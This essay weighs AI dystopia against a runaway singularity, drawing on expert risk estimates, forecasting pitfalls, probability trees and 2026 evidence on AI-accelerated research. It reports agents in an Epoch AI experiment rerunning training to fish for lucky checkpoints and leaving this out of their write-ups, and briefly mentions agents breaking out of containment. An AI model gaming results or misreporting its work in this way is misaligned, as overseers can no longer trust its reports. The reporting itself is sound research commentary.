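Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also said that the risk from present models is low (quoted in Common Dreams).

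Christiano published his estimates the same month, when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he put the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He thinks this could happen if AI takes over AI research and capabilities outpace alignment. He said the figures are subjective beliefs that show roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and are not based on a precise model.

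His statement carries some weight because it marks a change. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, describes him as having long believed in gradual, safe progress. A warning from someone who used to be among the more hopeful is more informative than another from a lifelong pessimist. Still, his statement and Hubinger's are each one person's judgement.

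Such odds are also hard to compare. Christiano gave a 15% chance of a loss of control within three years, after which "most people could die". Hubinger put the chance that all humans die within ten years at "above 10%". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10% chance of extinction and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Amodei has given 25%, but The Washington Times (2026) describes this as the chance of catastrophic consequences that include severe job disruption and dangerous misuse as well as a loss of control. His figure therefore includes dystopian outcomes and can't be compared directly with Nanda's.

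None of these people gave a separate probability for a lasting dystopia. Their estimates are evidence that some insiders consider a bad singularity a serious possibility, but not that those insiders consider it likelier than mass surveillance or mass unemployment.

### How much the question changes the answer

The form of a question can greatly change people's estimates of very small or unfamiliar risks. In a 2023 experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. Another group saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

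Grace doubts that this undermines her results. She argues that a respondent who meant one in a million would have typed 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a confused way of writing almost nothing. This is a fair defence of the claim that many researchers see a real risk, but not of the exact figure.

The Forecasting Research Institute initially misdescribed LEAP's best-known early result. In the panel's first round, in 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would later say that each description had best matched reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The institute presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected its wording in December 2025 after critics pointed out the error.

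A forecaster who is almost certain that a candidate will win with 55% of the vote isn't giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning. In the same way, an expert who is sure that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The correction doesn't affect the later forecasts for a rapid scenario, because those assume that it happens. But anyone calculating an overall probability has to multiply them by the chance of rapid progress. The rapid scenario contributes two percentage points to the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if that chance is 20%, and six if the chance is 60%.

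Precise definitions can also exclude relevant events. In the May and June round, experts gave a 50% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

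### Who answers, and who employs them

The choice of experts can change a forecast as much as the wording of the question. In February 2026, attendees of a summit for leading thinkers on AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median among the 59 who allowed their answers to be published was 25%, several times the figure from Grace's survey. The attendees have thought more about the subject than most researchers, but many chose their careers because they were already worried about it.

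Ignorance can distort answers in the other direction. Only 21% of the AI experts in a survey by Severin Field had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. This makes their confidence less informative, though they could still be right, since a person can dismiss a theory without knowing its name.

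About 85% of the people Grace's team contacted in 2023 did not take part. However, the invitations didn't mention risk, and hardly anyone who started the survey quit on reaching the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines also had the same median, 5%. That is good evidence that a worried minority did not produce the headline number. The London team's results are more vulnerable to nonresponse bias because its response rate was only 4%.

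The effects of money and loyalty are harder to measure. About a fifth of the experts in LEAP's second round worked in industry, and people who build AI may exaggerate its power or play down its dangers. Christiano's case shows the difficulty. The OpenAI Foundation gave him a seat on its safety committee, which gives him a reason to support the company's claim to take risk seriously. One reader of his statement thought the position had softened his tone. Another objected that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave with less integrity. When questioned, he confirmed that he had signed the company's standard agreement when he left its staff in 2021, including a promise not to disparage it, and had never said so publicly. He also said he holds no shares in OpenAI.

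A conflict of interest is most worrying when a statement serves the speaker's employer. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence is embarrassing for a company that sells itself on safety, so it deserves more trust than a boast would. His claim that AI could be powerful enough to kill everyone calls for more caution because it also promotes Anthropic's products.

### Have the experts been right so far?

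LEAP's experts underestimated progress in AI capabilities in spring 2026. METR measures AI agents by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. When LEAP's April round opened, the best system could complete tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success, and the median expert expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, less than three weeks later and with the survey still running, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, nearly all the progress experts had expected by the end of the year.

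One case isn't enough to judge forecasters by, and a forecast can be reasonable even if an unlikely event follows. The panel is cautious about the longer term too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In the April round, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected this in about 2050 if it happened at all. The definition was demanding, since AI would have to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. But because the panel underestimated a few months of progress by this much, it may well be underestimating the next ten years.

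Panelists have begun to raise their ratings of AI's future importance. Among experts who gave ratings in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's ten-point scale. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

Faster progress would make the forecasts for the rapid scenario more relevant, and those include both longer lives and higher risks of authoritarian rule and mass death. It would not show that experts are right about what happens to society in that scenario, because almost none of those predictions can be checked yet. Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions were good on technology but poor on society, which illustrates that success with one kind of forecast doesn't guarantee success with the other. Experts also disagree a great deal. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts to differences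 between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. A median of 10% can therefore hide one group that considers the danger negligible and another that would stop the technology immediately.

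## Why dystopia can look more probable than a singularity

Metaculus forecasters gave AI-Dystopia somewhat better odds than Singularia. In a comment on Aaronson and Barak's essay, Dimitris Papadimitriou went further and called a version of dystopia "the most probable by far" in the medium term. He imagined a messier version of the present, in which people cannot trust what they see, gradually lose their jobs and keep checking that their money is still in the bank.

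People who think dystopia is more likely than a singularity tend to argue that it doesn't require runaway AI, that it continues trends already visible, that many routes lead to it, and that ordinary human motives are enough to cause it. These arguments don't settle which is likelier, because that also depends on how likely runaway AI is.

### Dystopia without a breakthrough

Papadimitriou thought this future would be hard to avoid even if AI progress stalled, because the AI of 2023 was already nearly good enough to cause most of what he feared. If he was right, dystopia requires less AI progress than a singularity does.

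This shows only that dystopia becomes possible sooner, not that it is the likelier outcome, since AI could pass through that stage on the way to a singularity. Another reader, John Lawrence Aspden, doubted that AI would stop at the stage that AI-Dystopia and Futurama require. He couldn't see intelligent agents being content to remain tools, and he expected people to turn intelligent tools into agents. He therefore thought a fizzle or one of the two singularities was more likely.

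Futurama and AI-Dystopia need about the same technology, so a low technical requirement doesn't make either likelier than the other. Daniel Reeves, also commenting on the essay, expected Futurama if civilisation remained recognisable, but called the matter "almost inherently unpredictable".

### Harms people can already see

When Coxon's resignation put human extinction in the news in September 2026, several writers replied that AI was already doing serious harm. In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Grossman (2026) argues that these harms are multiplying, often because people overrate what AI can do. Israeli officers testified that they felt morally absolved of killing civilians when AI had selected the target. The American insurer UnitedHealth allegedly used a highly inaccurate model to deny claims. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*,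 Ball (2026) adds fraud, sexual images of children and deepfakes that undermine democracy. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) objects that presenting AI's future as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres, AI weapons and the executives who are getting rich.

These harms are a good reason to act now, but they are weaker evidence that dystopia is likely. Harms can grow while most people's lives improve. A forecast also has to include the benefits that a list of harms leaves out, such as AI catching illnesses early.

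Early impressions of a technology can also be too optimistic. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) recalls being an instant fan of smartphones and social media, but now thinks they may have been much less beneficial overall than they first seemed.

Some visible trends point towards a singularity instead. In *Archive for the ‘The Fate of Humanity’ Category*, Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago, sceptical computer scientists would have expected clear warning signs before any runaway, such as AI agents breaking out of containment, conspiring to hack websites and solving major mathematical problems. His current view starts from theirs and takes into account that such wild prophecies have come true. Anyone who extrapolates from today's harms should include these developments as well.

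### Many routes to a bad outcome

Aaronson and Barak's readers proposed new dystopias. One described "autocapitalism", in which AI agents run companies and pursue profit more ruthlessly than people do. Another expected elites to use AI to produce so many convincing falsehoods that people would split into tribes, each believing only its own side's AI.

Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, sorts the ways AI could go very badly within about a decade into five overlapping families:

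- people use AI to cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack;
- people lose control of misaligned AI;
- a few people concentrate wealth or political power in their own hands;
- authoritarian countries gain power over democracies;
- many smaller problems combine into a "hot mess" with no single cause.

Barak guesses that a bad outcome would be a hot mess. He compares it to the First World War, which no country involved intended to become a four-year global conflict.

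Other things being equal, a future that can come about in many ways is likelier than one that needs a particular sequence of events. But the number of routes on a list depends partly on how finely its author divides them. A reader called lewikee warned that people who see five possibilities without probabilities often assume 20% for each. On that assumption, dystopia gets 20% and the two singularities together get 40%. If AI-Dystopia were split into four kinds and all eight worlds had equal shares, dystopia would get 50%. Metaculus's mid-2025 forecasts for the five worlds were all within nine percentage points of 20%, which may be partly because some forecasters started from equal shares.

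The probabilities of different routes to dystopia can also be added only if no two routes can happen together. Five such routes, each with a 10% chance, give a 50% chance of at least one. If the routes are independent, the chance is 41%. But they might share a cause, such as weak courts and legislatures. Suppose there is a 20% chance that these institutions are too weak, in which case each route independently has a 50% chance. Otherwise, none of the routes can happen. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls to 19%.

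| Relation between the five routes | At least one happens | Three or more happen |
|---|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 50% | 0% |
| They are independent | 41% | 0.9% |
| They share a cause | 19% | 10% |

A shared cause therefore makes dystopia less likely than the length of the list suggests, but makes it much more likely that several failures happen together. This supports Barak's guess about the hot mess. A dystopia might also be harder to escape, because people would have several problems to fix and weak institutions to fix them with. Barak still thinks a good outcome is more likely than not.

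### Ordinary motives

Franzen sees a "much higher risk" in people using AI to hurt one another than in AI destroying humanity on its own. People have oppressed one another throughout history, so the first risk doesn't depend on a new theory of how machines behave.

Dystopia might not require malice. One of Aaronson and Barak's readers pointed out that companies can own one another in a loop and outvote their human shareholders. A group of automated companies could then keep accumulating assets without passing any on to people.

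But ordinary motives can also prevent a dystopia. A company that replaces its workers to save money may also sell cheaper medicine, and politicians who want re-election have to respond to suffering voters. Barak thinks a permanent underclass is untenable for this reason as long as democracy survives. The same motives could also produce a runaway, since companies that want to beat their rivals have good reason to automate AI research.

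Franzen is confident that AI won't exterminate humanity, because he believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it. If he is right, a good singularity is also more likely. But his belief is doubtful, because a system can understand what people value without sharing those values.

### Stories that feel likelier than they are

Barak sketches one way a hot mess could end in war. People blame AI for heavy job losses and turn against it. Construction of data centres slows, computing runs short, and companies reserve what they have for their most lucrative clients. Terrorists use AI in an attack, and the American government restricts all new models. China starts a secret programme. One side comes to believe it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

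Each of these eight steps sounds plausible, but if each had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would have only about a 6% chance.

People easily overlook that adding a condition to a scenario cannot make it more likely. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension alone, although the combination cannot happen without the suspension.

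Tversky and Kahneman published the results in 1983 and called this error the conjunction fallacy. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies it to futurists, who can make a forecast more convincing but less probable by adding details. A story can still be useful if it reveals a cause that forecasters had overlooked. They should then also raise their estimate for the outcome without the story's details. *Musings on scenario forecasting and AI* recommends writing scenarios by the rules of probability rather than those of fiction.

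The fallacy can inflate estimates of either future, because *AI 2027*, which ends in a singularity, and Barak's story, which doesn't need one, are both long chains of events. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people who judge by scenarios tend to favour an outcome reached by one series of likely steps over an equally probable outcome with many unlikely routes. Dystopia as a whole has many routes, so a reader who judges by *AI 2027* might underestimate it. A reader who signed as Freddie deBoer suspected a different bias. He thought people wanted to escape ordinary life so badly that they talked themselves into expecting utopia or apocalypse, when the most likely future was the same tiring, disappointing world.

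People make the error less often when they think in counts rather than percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, which is impossible because that group is part of the first. When the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made the mistake.

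### A worked example

The same method works for AI futures. Four numbers are enough for a simple version:

- p is the chance that AI runs away.
- f is the chance that it fizzles.
- w is the chance of a bad result if it does neither.
- s is the chance of a good result if it runs away.

The chances of the two outcomes are then

dystopia = (1 − p − f) × w

good singularity = p × s

Suppose, for illustration, that f is 10%, w is 40% and s is 50%. These numbers have no better basis than Hubinger's figure for the risk of extinction, which Ball complains seems "plucked out of thin air". They can only show how the ranking depends on the assumptions.

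If p, the probability that AI runs away, is 35%, then AI runs away in 70 of 200 possible futures. If it fizzles in another 20, 110 remain. If 40% of those 110 turn out badly, 44 futures are dystopias, or 22% of the total. If half of the 70 runaways turn out well, 35 futures are good singularities, or 17.5%. Dystopia is therefore more likely than a good singularity when p is 35%, but less likely when p is 60%.

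| Outcome | p = 35% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | 10% | 10% |
| Futurama | 33% | 18% |
| Dystopia | 22% | 12% |
| Good singularity | 17.5% | 30% |
| Bad singularity | 17.5% | 30% |

With these values of f, w and s, the two are equally likely when p is 40%. Dystopia is more likely than good and bad singularities combined only if p is below about 26%.

Which outcome is more likely also depends on w. If p is 35%, lowering w from 40% to 31% makes the good singularity more likely than dystopia. If p is 60%, dystopia cannot be the more likely outcome, because even a w of 100% would only make the two equally likely.

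Lowering s makes dystopia rank higher without making it more likely. If p is 35% and s is 20%, the chance of a good singularity falls to 7%, while the chance of dystopia stays at 22%. Someone can therefore rank dystopia above Singularia just because they expect most runaways to end in disaster.

Metaculus's mid-2025 forecasts imply a p of 36.5%, a w of about 48% and an s of about 55%. These values put AI-Dystopia ahead of Singularia, but the lead is fragile. A rise in p of about five points, to above 41%, would have put Singularia ahead if f, w and s had stayed the same.

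### Dystopia after a runaway

A runaway could still lead to dystopia, although this simple tree assumes it could not. The probability p describes only what happens to the machines, and a few rulers who controlled them could still run a recognisable society. *A Medium Scenario* (2025), a forecast of AI's impact over a few years, lists dystopia, utopia and extinction as possible results of superintelligence.

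Let d be the chance that a runaway leads to dystopia. The total chance of dystopia is then

(1 − p − f) × w + p × d

Raising p moves futures from the first part to the second. The total falls if d is smaller than w, stays the same if they are equal, and rises if d is larger. The table keeps f at 10%, w at 40% and s at 50%, so d can be at most 50%.

| Chance that a runaway leads to dystopia (d) | Total chance of dystopia, p = 35% | Total chance of dystopia, p = 60% |
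|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 12% |
| 20% | 29% | 24% |
| 40% | 36% | 36% |
| 50% | 39.5% | 42% |

The value of d depends partly on what people consider dystopian. In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, Aaronson hopes for a single superintelligence that would meet everyone's material needs and stop people from harming one another or building an AI that could overthrow it. He would accept this future "in a heartbeat", given the realistic alternatives. Barak doesn't consider a future good if AI or a few unelected people control humanity, even if everyone is materially well off. Aaronson and Barak, who devised the five worlds, might therefore disagree about whether such a future belongs in s or d.

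Measures that reduce p can also increase w. For example, Barak warns that enforcing a pause in AI development might concentrate power. In the simple tree, a pause that lowered p from 60% to 35% but raised w from 40% to 60% would increase the chance of dystopia from 12% to 33%. A pause that gave governments time to protect people could instead lower w.

The tree also shows only how each future ends. Suppose p is 60% and half of the runaways come after a period of dystopia. People would then live through a dystopia in 42% of futures, though only 12% would end in one. If p is 35%, dystopia is more likely than a good singularity before counting any recoveries. But if societies recovered from half of the dystopias, lasting ones would make up only 11% of futures, against 17.5% for good singularities. Dystopia would remain more likely only if about four in five lasted. The ranking therefore depends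 on p, w and whether a dystopia would last.

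## Evidence on whether AI progress will run away

Whether dystopia or singularity is likelier depends heavily on the chance that AI progress runs away, meaning that each improvement speeds up the next and the pace keeps rising. Fast progress alone would not show a runaway. Until recently, people estimated the chance of one mostly from models and surveys. In 2026 researchers collected more direct evidence, some of it inside an AI company and some from experiments in which AI agents tried to do research alone.

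### Anthropic's year of double progress

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The group had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

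The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got a ratio of only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Its figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic's rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

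METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, that means the pace rose to 1.9 times its old level but would have risen to about 1.2 times without AI, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast.

Outsiders cannot check that guess. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers go faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had also been more confident in public than in private. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic announced in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure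 plausible.

It is hard to say which way Anthropic's interests would have biased the result. Chan and Huamani note that METR accepts no payment and that the assessment came out shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market debut (*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Evidence that a company's progress is accelerating might appeal to investors, but it might also appeal to politicians who want to regulate the company.

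When Anthropic's unreleased models are charted alongside the public ones, the data don't fit a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone do fit that explanation, so people who follow only those could reasonably have missed the acceleration.

### How much faster are the researchers?

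Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks the doubling implies a far larger speed-up of Anthropic's researchers. Cotra's calculation, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), starts from the fact that models improve through both bigger training runs and better software. If each used to supply half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. If software used to supply two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for doubts about METR's figures.

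Improving software in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, doubling the pace of software progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that researchers today would need to work roughly ten times as fast.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, which fits, but such reports are poor evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May and objected to its small sample and its framing. It also cited earlier research in which people had trouble judging how much AI helped them.

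Cotra's result can be read as evidence for or against runaway progress. If labour has already grown tenfold, Anthropic is further along than the word "doubling" suggests, and a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But in the same calculation, that tenfold growth has only doubled the pace of progress, because computing power is limited and new ideas are getting harder to find. The extrapolation also assumes that the acceleration will compound, which one year of faster progress cannot establish.

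### Anthropic's automation chart

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how they divide their computing power. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. The chart of AI-led research sorts work by level of automation. In September 2026, level 4 was rising, while level 5, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was at 0%. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic claimed in May that Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged.

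The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extended the chart's trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This is a risky extrapolation. Companies usually automate the easiest tasks first, so the last tenth may take much longer than the tenth before it. The share of tasks AI does also doesn't measure its share of the value. If AI does 95 of a project's 100 tasks and a person chooses the question, that choice may still determine whether the project was worth doing.

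### From proofs to AI research

*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) describes a single week of November 2026 in which an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. That same week, Anthropic and OpenAI posted separate proofs, five hours apart, that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic computations that had been open for 47 years.

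In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presents AI's success in mathematics as a preview of what will happen in AI development. Patel forecasts AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

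Such results are evidence against the old suspicion that AI can only recombine existing ideas. How far they carry over to AI research depends on how easily a researcher can tell success from failure. Software can check a formal proof line by line. Some AI research is almost as easy to check, such as the search for a way to train an equally good model with less computing, though each attempt uses processor time. But no program can check whether a researcher has chosen the right question to use the computing on. A mathematician also worked on the Riemann proof, so it is evidence of what people can do with AI rather than what AI can do unaided.

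Salvaggio argues that the same doubt applies to the METR assessment. Benchmarks tend to use questions that a computer can mark, and METR did not say which benchmarks went into its estimate. The index could therefore rise twice as fast while the skills most needed for research improve more slowly.

### Agents working alone

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested those skills by asking agents to invent a training method. The researchers picked a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, with which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They also picked two models that had never seen the paper about it, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each model got 3,000 hours of processor time, no internet access, and the task of beating a strong existing method.

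After adjusting for how much Sol's version slowed training, the researchers found that it achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying known techniques. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the paper and still fell short of its result, as did Fable 5 when given the text, so carrying out the idea was evidently hard too.

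This was one invention in one area of AI research, and it was a published success. No human team attempted the task with the same budget, so nobody knows how many good researchers would have done better than 15%.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a vaguer task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model receives data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional processor time to write a paper on each. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

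They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had dropped their best hypotheses after small, weak experiments. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work, and both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. The agents did much better at engineering. They fixed every bug except one fault in the software that ran them, although nine of the eleven collaborators who were asked beforehand and answered had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

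Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the study, also have a public position to defend. Bias probably didn't decide the outcome, since the AI reviewers found many of the same faults and a second run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. The more serious limitation, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, is that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much is improving a metric. If most of it is improving metrics, an agent that writes bad papers could still speed it up a great deal.

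These findings are compatible with METR's, because METR studied people working with AI, including models that Anthropic had not released, while both experiments studied older models working without people. AI can double a company's pace long before it can replace the staff. But in the simple growth model, a runaway begins when AI does all the research, and the summer's models were well short of that.

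### Narayanan's separate steps

Anthropic's chart prompted talk of an intelligence explosion. Narayanan replied in September that people were conflating six different things, each of which can happen without the next: delegating a task to AI, automating the task, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement, and an intelligence explosion.

The evidence for the early steps comes from software companies. Many now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need programmers. They release software only moderately faster, and the benefits to users are unclear. Narayanan expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving them the work in between, which is hard to specify but essential. In science, individual researchers have become more productive, but collective progress has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, because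 people who consult similar models will tend to have similar ideas. At the final step, even AI that improves itself would run into obstacles outside the laboratory.

The weakest link is between automating a process and making faster progress. Two months later METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled while people still ran the process, so a company can evidently reach the fourth step without completing the third. Narayanan could answer that benchmark scores are the kind of visible output that people mistake for progress. That may be right about science in general, but it is less convincing about AI research, where a model that is better at well-specified tasks is also a better tool for building the next one.

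The distinction between faster progress and an explosion holds up much better. If METR is right about the cause, AI already helps to improve AI, but this feedback can make progress level off at a faster pace instead of accelerating forever.

### What forecasters expected from automated research

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the fourth wave of the LEAP survey, held in November and December 2025, which covered signs that AI was speeding up its own development. The forecasts were for steady growth. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, or about 17% a year, and the leading AI companies' value per employee to rise by about 40% by the end of 2030. For the best model's score on a benchmark of hard programming problems, the median forecast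 was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

None of those questions asked directly how much AI would speed up research, but a small 2025 pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute did. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that, before 2029, some two-year period would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' 8%. When asked to suppose that AI outperformed people at month-long, open-ended research projects, the experts gave a median of 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%, so the superforecasters moved most of the way to the experts' view. A single respondent can shift the median in groups this small, but the answers suggest that tests like the one by Kirgis and colleagues bear more on forecasters'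 disagreement than coding benchmarks do.

### Faster laboratories, slower society

The pilot also asked about upheavals outside the laboratory, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts gave each a median chance above 18%, and the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. The two groups still disagreed when told to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, so people can agree about the pace of AI research and still expect it to have very different effects on the world.

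A high score on a capability index doesn't make a model a good employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its staff's work and none met its standard for employees. Two of the six led Epoch AI's capability index, which was the basis for the index METR used to measure Anthropic's acceleration. Even if a model met the standard, organisations would still have to adopt it, and Kapoor and colleagues expect adoption to be slow.

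Their argument is weakest where a few people can act without waiting for anyone else to adopt AI. A company with a large lead could use its own models to win markets, influence or military contracts, and how quickly it adopts AI itself would matter more than how quickly the average office does.

### Telling a runaway from a steady climb

Suppose Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in the past year, measured at the old pace. If each of the next two years also brings two years' worth, the three-year total is six. If they bring four and then eight, the total is 14. If the easy gains run out and they bring 1.5 and then 1.25, the total is 4.75. The first year is the same in every case, so measuring the pace in 2027 will be more informative than refining the estimate for 2026.

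| What to measure | Steady climb | Runaway |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly progress, after allowing for growth in computing | Rises, then levels off | Keeps rising |
| Time needed to build and deploy a better AI researcher | Stays about the same | Keeps shrinking |
| Open-ended research by agents alone | Experts keep rejecting it | It matches good human work |
| The research tasks hardest to automate | People go on doing them | AI takes them over too |

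The time each generation of AI takes limits how explosive growth can be, and Ord thinks measuring it has been neglected. Epoch AI lists more than sixty kinds of work in AI research and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The average rating could be misleading, because if 58 tasks score 5 and two essential ones score 1, the pace of research will depend on those two.

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the data behind the debate is less reliable than most people realise and that experiments are now the best way to improve that data. For instance, a company could halve the computing power that some of its teams have for experiments and see whether extra AI labour makes up for the loss. If it does, a shortage of chips is less likely to stop AI progress from running away.

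Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow. A test that the best models nearly always pass cannot show further acceleration. The AI companies also own the most useful data. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the unredacted METR report. Without some disclosure of this kind, the public would probably learn of runaway progress only when the models were released.

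## Whether societies can correct the harm, and whether a bad order would last

Even without runaway progress, AI could make life worse for most people. How much that matters depends on whether they could correct the harm and whether a regime could use AI to stop them permanently. The industrial revolution is the closest precedent for a change as large as an AI dystopia would require, and British workers' wages lagged behind it for about sixty years.

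### How British wages caught up

The economic historian Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, compared what British workers produced with what their pay could buy. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but the average real wage by only 12%. If wages had kept pace, they would have been about 30% higher in 1840. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%, which closed most of the gap. Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, as the pause was ending.

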